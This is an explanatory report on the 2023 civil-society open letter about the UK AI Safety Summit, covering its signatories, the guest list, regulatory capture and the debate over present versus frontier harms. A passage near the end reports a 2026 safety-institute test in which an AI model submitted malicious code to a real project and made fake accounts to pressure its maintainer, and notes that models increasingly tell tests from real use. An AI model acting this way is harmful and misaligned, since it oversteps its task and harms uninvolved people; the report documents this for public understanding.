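# The October 2023 civil-society open letter on the UK AI Safety Summit

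## What did the letter say, and who signed it?

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 trade unions, charities, campaign groups and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, about the AI Safety Summit, which his government was to open two days later. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity". They complained that it had marginalised the people AI already affects most and that it dwelt on remote dangers. The letter was part of a wider dispute about whether governments should deal first with the harm AI systems already do to people or with catastrophes that more capable systems might cause later.

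### The summit

The government held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak had made AI a priority and wanted the UK to host the first global meeting on its safety. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published some weeks beforehand, set out a focus on "frontier AI", the government's term for models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

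The organisers focused on misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that behave in ways people don't intend. The government left bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation to other international forums and to domestic policy. It also limited attendance to about 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities and rights groups.

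In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society in London four days before the letter appeared, Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI altogether. The letter's signatories used the term existential risk for this danger, that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that hundreds of experts had signed earlier that year and that ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he argued that governments had to act anyway because the possible consequences were so grave.

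Sunak's plan included no new law. He objected that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it, and said the state should not let them go on "marking their own homework". But he also promised "not to rush to regulate", arguing that ministers could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce to build its own expertise, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. At Bletchley, he would seek the first international statement on the nature of those risks. He also said that civil society representatives would attend.

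### The text

The letter is about 300 words long, and the TUC, the federation of most British trade unions, reproduced it in full in a press release. The signatories began by quoting the government's introduction to the summit, in which officials wrote that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". If so, the people whose lives and work will change have a claim to be heard, and the signatories' first complaint rests on that claim. They wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited", which implies that some groups did have a part in it.

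The signatories then criticised the summit's agenda. They described the summit as "a closed door event" and as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. In the same sentence they said that the corporations building these systems "now seek to shape the rules". They did not explain the connection, but they apparently suspected that a company that helps decide which dangers count as serious may steer attention towards hypothetical ones and away from the products it already sells.

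Against the remote risks the signatories set harms that people feel "in the here and now", and gave a list:

- dismissal from a job "by algorithm"
- unfair profiling of loan applicants by identity or postcode
- "authoritarian biometric surveillance", a category that includes facial recognition
- "discredited predictive policing", in which software forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it
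- small businesses and artists "squeezed out" while a few large technology companies gain power

The last item, the squeeze on artists and small firms, is a different kind of problem from the others. It comes from the structure of a market, whereas a rejected loan applicant objects to a particular decision, and the remedies would have little in common. The signatories cited no cases or figures for any of the five items.

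The signatories then wrote that dealing with these problems "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". The letter's position on future risks depends on this claim, but they gave no argument for it. One possible argument is that an inspectorate that had learned to examine hiring software would already have staff, legal powers and some experience when a more dangerous system appeared. It is much less clear how far that experience would help with a model that can assist in making a pathogen, and the letter does not address this.

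The letter ends with a demand that people with a wide range of expertise, and the communities most exposed to harm, have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in "the work that has to follow". The summit was two days away, so only the demand about later work could have had much practical effect. The signatories did not specify how many seats would be equal, who should fill them or what powers would go with them.

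The letter was less radical than some readers have thought. Its signatories dismissed existential risks as remote and speculative, but they did not deny that AI poses future risks, and they treated managing those risks as necessary. They did not ask Sunak to cancel or postpone the summit, and they did not propose a law, though some of them wanted one. In Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), the shopworkers' union's announcement that it had signed, general secretary Paddy Lillis called for "a proper legal framework" to protect workers' rights and give them a voice when employers bring in new technology. The letter itself dealt only with who should take part and what should be emphasised.

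The press release, a separate document, is harsher than the letter. Its opening summary describes the event as "dominated by Big Tech", a phrase that the letter does not contain. In the release, Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the TUC, said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Abby Burke, a policy manager at the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, complained in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* of an agenda focused on "future, apocalyptic risks" and accused the government of having "excluded" those who experience harm. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign Connected by Data wrote of the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests" in his organisation's version of the release, published under his name as *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

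Journalists soon confused the two documents. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* attributed Burke's phrase "apocalyptic risks" to the letter, and also reported the signatories as saying that affected workers and communities had no representation at all. The difference matters when checking the letter against events, because a single union official on the guest list would disprove a claim of total exclusion but not the letter's wording, "selective and limited".

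### The signatories

The TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The TUC had 48 member unions at the time, with 5.5 million members in total. Connected by Data campaigns to give communities what it calls "a powerful say" in decisions about data and AI, and the same phrase appears in the letter's closing demand. Open Rights Group works on privacy and free expression online through public campaigns and court cases.

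Unions made up a large part of the list of signatories. Computer Weekly named Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists and United Tech and Allied Workers among the British ones. Usdaw, which also signed, had more than 350,000 members, most of them in retail. Three federations from outside the UK were much larger. The AFL-CIO in the United States represented 60 unions and 12.5 million workers. The European Trade Union Confederation had 45 million members through 93 organisations in 41 countries, and the International Trade Union Confederation had 191 million in 167 countries and territories. These totals can't be added together, because national federations such as the TUC belong to the international ones. They count everyone the federations represent, whether or not each member supported the letter.

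The human rights organisations that signed included Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now. The technology organisations included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York; and the Open Data Institute, which Tim Berners-Lee co-founded. A few of the individual signatories had worked close to government. Computer Weekly highlighted Tabitha Goldstaub and Neil Lawrence. Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers. Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, until ministers disbanded the board in September 2023.

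The letter had more than 100 signatories, including people who signed for themselves. One of two recurring mistakes about the list is that more than 100 organisations signed. The coordinators are partly to blame. In the first line of their release they correctly counted more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", but a few lines later they wrote more than 100 "civil society organisations".

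The second mistake concerns the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, a news item from the week of the summit, lists the institute and the AI Council among the signatories. The TUC had written that "individuals associated to" these bodies signed. The institute itself would have been an odd signatory, since it was partnering with the UK Government on the preparations and was due to host one of four official pre-summit events on 11 October.

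### "Fired from your job by algorithm"

One signatory, Worker Info Exchange, could have supplied an example of the first harm on the list. The non-profit helps drivers and couriers obtain the data that platforms hold about them. In April 2023 it helped a group of drivers win an appeal in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The dispute was about algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers.

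Four Uber drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, had lost access to the app after the company accused them of fraud. The messages that three of them received gave no details of the alleged fraud. According to the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first compared a driver's activity with dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud, and then two employees in Uber's risk team were supposed to look at the other facts and decide.

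The parties fought over the second stage. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. If Uber's employees really made the decisions, there was no breach. In 2021 the district court had believed the company. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts that Uber told the judges a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

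On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati explains that Uber had not shown what its employees contributed, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an in-person interview before closing the account, which the court accepted as a sign of real human involvement.

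The court decided two related cases about access to data on the same day, one against each company. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the court also treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions, so the drivers could demand to know the logic behind them. The companies could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets. In the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) nevertheless considered the rulings only a partial victory, because the court had limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Workers cannot invoke that right if a manager takes the final step, however heavily the manager relies on the software. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the same provision more generously in 2020.

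Uber was slow to comply. On 5 October 2023, less than four weeks before the letter, the district court found that the company had still not given two of the drivers a meaningful explanation of the automated part of their dismissal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), to which the British drivers belonged, puts the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The union was a party to the dispute, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, gives the same figures.

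In August 2026, after a separate complaint, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board, the umbrella body for Europe's privacy regulators, traces the case to 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings, with no human involvement. Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has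 appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

When the signatories wrote of dismissal by algorithm, a court had already found that it had happened, though only to three people, and the employer had argued that humans made the decisions. A program that checks trips against dozens of fraud rules is far from frontier AI as the government defined it, so even a well-run summit on frontier AI would have had no reason to discuss these drivers.

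### Press coverage

The coordinators' log of the coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 numbered entries for the week from 30 October to 6 November. The Financial Times broke the story as an exclusive. The log includes the Guardian, the Daily Mail, Bloomberg, New Scientist, Scientific American and the news agencies AFP and Associated Press. Connected by Data's spokespeople appeared on the BBC's six o'clock and ten o'clock television news and on broadcasters as far away as Australia.

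The total somewhat overstates the letter's coverage. Three of the online entries link to articles with the same headline about cutting-edge AI and risks to humanity, and three more share another headline, so the coordinators evidently counted some agency stories several times. They also described the online items as "mostly" referring to the letter or the release, so some may not have mentioned either. Even so, the 300-word letter had reached the main evening news in the week of the event it criticised. Far fewer people visited the letter's website, where the coordinators recorded about 4,600 unique visitors by 6 November (they typed the year as 2024, probably in error for 2023).

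## Was the summit closed, and did large technology companies dominate it?

The summit was closed to anyone without an invitation, as meetings of ministers usually are, but civil society took part. The government's records fit the signatories' wording, "selective and limited", better than the claims of outright exclusion that some of them made to the press. Companies made up a third of the organisations on the guest list. They had much more weight on the second day, when a smaller group discussed how governments would test new models.

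### The guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 confirmed attendees. Of these, 46 are under a joint heading for academia and civil society, 40 are from industry, 27 are governments other than the UK's, and 7 are multilateral organisations, such as the United Nations and the OECD.

Of the 46, seventeen are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes. Roughly seven study catastrophic risks from advanced AI or fund research on them, including the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction Sunak had quoted. About six are known mainly for work on the rights of people whom AI already affects. One of these, the Algorithmic Justice League, campaigns against bias in software such as facial recognition. Most of the other sixteen are think tanks, learned academies and research institutes,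 but a few fit the heading poorly. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds research, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company also listed under industry.

The list of participants includes no trade union or federation of unions. Liberty, Amnesty International and Privacy International, which all signed the letter, are also missing. Two other signatories are listed, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which is represented by the Mozilla Foundation. Verdict quoted Kate Bell of the TUC as complaining that "unions and wider civil society have been denied proper representation". Unions in fact had no representation at all, but whether the complaint is right about civil society as a whole depends on what counts as proper representation.

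The industry entries were more varied than the phrase "Big Tech" suggests. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40, of which 18 were large, established firms and 16 were start-ups or growing companies. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft attended, but so did small research groups such as EleutherAI. But counting names understates the largest firms' reach. Google had a second entry through its laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon was about to put billions into Anthropic.

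### What the public knew beforehand

The signatories could not have checked any of this when they published the letter. A week earlier, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023) described several failed attempts to get the attendee list from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and that this was normal for such summits. UKTN (2023) found that there was still no official list on 24 October. According to the change log on the UK government's introductory page, officials added the list on 31 October, one day after the letter and one day before the summit. Signatories who had been invited presumably knew it, which may be why the coordinators wrote of limited involvement rather than none.

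The list is also not an exact record of who came. In November 2023 an MP asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list. In the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister Saqib Bhatti gave only a link to the list already online. Two months later, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), Bhatti explained that these were the organisations that had confirmed before the event, and promised a more detailed list once officials had dealt with data protection. Without the invitation list, it is impossible to rule out that the government invited a union that declined, though the TUC's complaints make that very unlikely.

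During the summit, the organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported, and the chairs summarised the discussions in a livestream at the end of the first day. The letter's phrase "closed door event" was therefore accurate, but it is a weak criticism by itself, because ministers and companies tend to be franker without the press and the government published the programme and summaries.

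### The second day

The second day had a separate guest list. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, described the arrangement to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after the summit ended (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Sunak chaired a parallel meeting for a group of "like-minded" countries and nine AI developers. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers added the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's company. All nine agreed that governments could test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

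The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that leaders and developers met "representatives from civil society" on 2 November, but does not give their number. Byline Times had wrongly expected the government to exclude civil society from that day entirely. The AI Now Institute described its executive director, Amba Kak, as one of three civil-society representatives at the meeting.

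If that figure is right, there were three developers for every civil-society guest in the room where companies and governments settled the testing agreement. This is better evidence that Big Tech dominated the summit than anything in the full guest list, though the letter's coordinators did not know it when they made that charge. However, the figure comes from a participant who was complaining about the numbers, and governments also outnumbered civil society.

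### The government's defence

Neither Downing Street nor the technology department appears to have replied to the letter publicly. Computer Weekly's report on the letter's publication quoted no response, only Sunak's speech from the previous week. Ministers and officials did defend the guest list in Parliament and in a paper on their preparations.

On 23 October the minister Paul Scully told MPs that the summit was limited to around 100 participants because it needed "a small but international discussion" to achieve its objectives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). About 150 people attended. A limit of either size would have excluded most of the letter's signatories, but it can't explain why the participant list had three entries from Oxford and none from a union.

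Civil society may also have been a late addition to the plan. In July, an MP asked how the department had consulted civil society about the summit. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scully named countries, technology companies and researchers as the participants. For civil society, he pointed to a consultation on AI regulation in general. In a later answer, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said it looked forward to welcoming civil society to Bletchley Park.

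The government's fuller defence was that people without a seat had already been able to give their views. In a paper on pre-summit engagement, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials acknowledged that attendance was limited and counted 24 preparatory events, most with a minister present. The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the industry association techUK and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. There were also separate roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Hundreds of people and organisations attended, and others asked questions online, for example in a session that Donelan held on LinkedIn. The officials called this a "truly inclusive public dialogue".

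The officials reported that participants had raised bias, discrimination, disinformation and job losses, so they did hear about the harms in the letter. But no union appears among the partners, and the paper mentions none among the participants. The officials attributed no view to anyone by name and included some points that only one person had made, so readers cannot tell whether the concern about jobs came from workers, academics or employers.

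On 26 October, Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former general secretary of the TUC, asked how workers would be heard at the summit and whether the government planned to invite a TUC representative. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He did not answer the question about an invitation, but he thanked trade union representatives for their "engagement" and "the analysis they have shared", and hoped to continue "after the Summit". Unions had evidently talked to the government, but Camrose did not say which ones, what they had discussed, or whether they had attended any of the 24 events.

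Twenty-four consultation events can reach far more people than one conference, and a small charity may find it easier to make its case at a meeting on its own subject. But people who were only consulted in advance couldn't answer the companies at the summit. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that developers had presented their safety policies at the roundtables and that campaigners, researchers and ministers had told them these were "not good enough". She wanted more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

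Even so, the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, was an agreement between governments. Campaigners who attended could try to persuade the people who had negotiated it, but they could not amend it or refuse to sign.

At the committee hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, that some organisations had felt left out. Mian thought some of the reporting was "probably slightly overdone". He argued that not all the civil-society guests were interested in only one kind of risk, and the guest list supports that claim. Asked later about the government's use of outside advisers, he said the organisers had made a judgment about which countries, companies, universities and civil-society groups "should be part of this conversation". He did not say what criteria they used, so it is still unclear why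 they invited a group that studies workers' problems but not one that workers had joined.

### Civil society inside and outside Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, twelve of the civil-society guests issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Seven of the signatories were organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League. The other five were individuals, including Marietje Schaake of Stanford and Deborah Raji of Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation.

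They wanted governments to enforce existing laws against the harm AI was already doing and to pass new ones where necessary, with independent testing, legal liability and penalties. Their first example of harm was algorithmic management and its effect on workers' pay and autonomy. For any international work that followed the summit, including the planned safety institutes, they set three priorities:

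- researchers should study AI where people use it, as well as in the laboratory, and should ask whether AI is the right tool for the job at all
- research that informs policy should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to systems
- governments should not wait for more research before introducing basic protections such as mandatory transparency and testing

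The twelve also argued that society would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow" without institutions, laws and powers to deal with today's, a point missing from the letter. This makes the link between present and future risks clearer, but it doesn't show that the same institutions would suit both.

The invited groups that signed the statement acknowledged that the government had included "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and that theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few". They asked particularly for more people from outside the Global North. Their statement therefore confirms the letter's complaint about limited participation. But it also makes it hard to believe that the organisers had picked only friendly critics, because it demanded regulation. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank on extreme risks, so that demand was not confined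 to people who thought those risks a distraction.

Kak raised the complaint at the second day's meeting. In a speech published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak told ministers and chief executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Kak argued that if everyone assumes larger models are better, developers need ever more chips, computing capacity and data, all of which a few companies control. She named Nvidia in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, and called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". Clifford later conceded part of the economic argument to MPs, saying that very few companies could afford to train the largest models and that delegates had often asked whether such concentration was right.

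People without an invitation to the summit could attend the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events held in London and around the UK from 30 October to 3 November, which covered a wider range of subjects. Its People's Panel, a group of citizens, followed the events, considered the summit's results and recommended a system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making". Connected by Data, one of the letter's three coordinators, helped edit the Fringe's final report. Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, told PoliticsHome that nobody from the opposition front bench had been invited to Bletchley and that he would speak at a fringe event instead.

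The day before the summit, Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, spoke at a parallel meeting called the AI and Society Forum. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she described software that recruits, directs and assesses workers, and proposed governing it through collective agreements between unions and employers. She argued that such agreements can deal with a particular workplace, and that the parties can change them quickly when the technology changes. This was practical knowledge about controlling AI after an employer has bought it, and few of the guests at Bletchley could have offered it from experience. Events like the forum gave critics an audience, but no opportunity to question the companies in front of ministers.

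### Regulatory capture

The letter's signatories feared what economists and political scientists call regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are meant to govern. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group told Byline Times that technology companies had "a really vested interest" in moving the discussion of harm into a theoretical future.

Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* also noted that the summit's programme used the phrase "frontier AI", which resembled the name of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading developers had set up to promote safety in their own industry. The Forum was on the guest list. The similarity shows that officials and companies shared a vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the companies chose the agenda. Ministers worried about the most capable models would have needed some word for them.

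The communiqué's signatories also warned that governments which relied mainly on a small part of the industry to explain the dangers of AI would concentrate power further and end up with unsuitable rules. Ministers will find it difficult to overrule developers if they believe that only developers understand AI. Peta Masters, one of the academics in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), suspected that leading developers had an interest in trying "to mystify non-specialists".

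At the committee hearing, Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether safety rules might burden small companies so heavily that only the big developers could survive. Clifford agreed that this would be "a huge risk" but denied that the summit had amounted to regulatory capture. He said the organisers' principle was that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny", and that the companies that had to open their models to testing were the very large ones.

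This is a good answer to the fear that large companies will use regulation to keep out small ones. Some participants in the government's preparatory events had also raised that fear. The letter's signatories were more worried that the large companies would escape binding rules altogether, which this answer doesn't address. Clifford told the same committee that the testing agreement was voluntary and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". Kak welcomed independent testing but thought the agreement would remain "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national law.

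A stronger argument for including the companies is that, in 2023, only developers could give outsiders access to unreleased models. The government had no law that could force them to, so access required their consent, and a public promise to heads of government is harder to break than a private one. Developers also knew things about their systems that campaigners and officials could not find out alone.

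The companies' knowledge had limits. Clifford argued that the state should test for the worst cyber and biological threats, partly because private companies didn't know enough about those threats to test for them adequately. Van Huffelen got the impression from the roundtables that developers did not know exactly what their own products were doing. These limits don't make it wrong to have invited the companies, but they weaken the case for treating them as the chief authorities on risk. Inviting them also did not require leaving out unions.

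It is harder to say whether capture had occurred. Evidence for it would be a decision that the companies obtained against the public interest, which a guest list can't show. One contributor to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* called Bletchley "a good start" and treated capture by the technology giants as something to prevent in later talks. That seems about right on the evidence of the summit alone. The companies had unusually good access and left without new legal duties, but they also accepted outside testing, and Sunak had ruled out a rush to legislation before the summit began.

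### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

The question of industry influence came up again in September 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic, one of the nine developers from the second day. The Stack reported that he would be managing director for international affairs, responsible for the company's work with governments outside North America. He initially planned to remain chair of ARIA, the funding agency the government had listed among its academic and civil-society guests in 2023.

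On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that Matt Clifford chairing ARIA while holding a role at Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what checks the government had made before agreeing. Three days later Clifford resigned from ARIA so that the new job would not become "a distraction" from its work, Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, still asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict, and asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior public roles and technology companies.

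Neither MP mentioned the summit. Clifford's official role in it ended on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), almost three years before he joined Anthropic. His move shows how easily people pass between the government's AI work and the companies it deals with, and critics may reasonably worry that the prospect of such jobs makes officials more sympathetic to those companies. But it is not evidence that he expected the job in 2023 or favoured Anthropic at Bletchley. His position at the time is more relevant, because he ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, many of them in AI. Running the firm, which he told MPs about openly, gave him a commercial interest in the industry, though more obviously in its small companies than in its large ones.

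Sunak later became an adviser to Anthropic too. The official advice letter about that role, on the UK government's website, does address his time in office. It records one meeting with the company, at a roundtable, and possible contact at large events such as the summit, and concludes that there was "no suggestion" he had taken any decision in expectation of the role.

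## Did the focus on frontier AI push present harms aside?

The focus on frontier AI largely pushed present harms aside at the summit. Only one of the four sessions on risk dealt with AI's effects on society, and the published summaries of the discussions don't mention workers. There is much less evidence that it did so elsewhere, and the main experiment on the question found no consistent effect on what the public worries about.

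The signatories objected to the agenda for three reasons. They thought that frontier risks were remote and speculative, that attention to those risks displaced harms people already suffer (the distraction argument), and that dealing with present harms would prepare society for later ones. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone who takes extinction seriously may still object when ministers neglect unfair dismissals.

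### The agenda at Bletchley

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of the eight roundtables on the first day. Four covered risks, and the other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Three of the risk roundtables were about misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, and loss of control. Marietje Schaake, who also signed the communiqué by civil-society guests, chaired the fourth, on the integration of frontier AI into society.

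Schaake's session reached a conclusion close to the letter's position. According to its summary, known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The summary also recommended that governments make better use of existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, evaluate AI in the settings where people use it, and include a wide range of citizens on advisory boards.

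Similar concerns came up in other sessions. Participants in the scientists' session warned about concentration of power and called safety a "sociotechnical challenge", meaning that it depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. Those in Michelle Donelan's session on developers concluded that company policies did not remove the need for governments to regulate. The discussion was broader than the programme suggested, but none of the summaries mentions jobs, facial recognition or predictive policing. The summaries are short lists of points, so a delegate may have raised one of these subjects without it being recorded.

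*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) shows the same imbalance. The 28 countries and the European Union recognised that AI was already used in employment, housing and justice and posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues governments needed to address, and called them all "critically important". They also wrote that civil society would have to work with governments, companies and academics on safety.

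However, the governments set out a programme of work only for frontier risk. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of it, develop policies in response, support a research network and meet again in 2024. On bias and rights, they welcomed the efforts of other international forums.

### How remote were the risks?

In 2023 the summit's participants agreed with part of the first claim. The roundtable on loss of control described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and had little ability to act in the real world. The participants thought that no current model posed an existential risk. They also thought it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escaped human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out.

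"Speculation" was thus a fair word for the fear of losing control, but less fair for misuse. The roundtable on misuse concluded that the best models already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons.

A remote risk can also deserve attention. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article written partly in reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Sunak had made much the same argument in his speech before the summit. The principle is sound, but it doesn't tell a government how much time or money to spend on a risk whose probability nobody can estimate well.

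The evidence has changed a good deal since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 for the second *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments started at Bletchley. They found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

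The report was more cautious about loss of control, concluding that current systems still lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were getting better at working autonomously. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testing could miss dangerous abilities.

More direct evidence came in July 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced under another name before the summit. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned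 incident' during cyber testing*, reported that the problems had also emerged in tests of an OpenAI model.

The test conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and that the safeguards on the company's general-release models were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

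The institute's researchers then repeated the scenario in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

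All three reasons the roundtable gave in 2023 now look much weaker. A model that opens accounts to pressure a stranger is pursuing a goal over several steps and acting in the real world, using a method nobody prompted it to choose. This is still a long way from human extinction. People set the task and gave the model internet access, and they could investigate and tighten their procedures afterwards.

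Some researchers still reject the wider forecast. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges the sequence behind two prominent predictions of catastrophe, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal aims. The article predates the incident, which doesn't establish that sequence either. People have now observed misuse of frontier models and harmful conduct by them, but existential risk remains a prediction.

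This weakens the letter's first claim but not the other two. If anything, a more credible danger is more likely to take up ministers' time at the expense of other subjects. A model's misconduct in a security test also doesn't show whether stronger protection for workers would help to prevent it.

### The distraction argument

Some critics of the focus on existential risk objected mainly to how researchers studied safety. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says the article argues against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI within the social systems around it. Lazar and Nelson did not dismiss future dangers. Data & Society, a research group that still makes this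 case, quotes their view in *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that only such an approach can limit "current and potential dangers".

Others objected to the term "frontier AI" itself, as Helfrich did in "The harms of terminology: Why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'", an article cited in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, terms affect policy agendas and how well laws work, and "frontier AI" was central to the 2023 summit.

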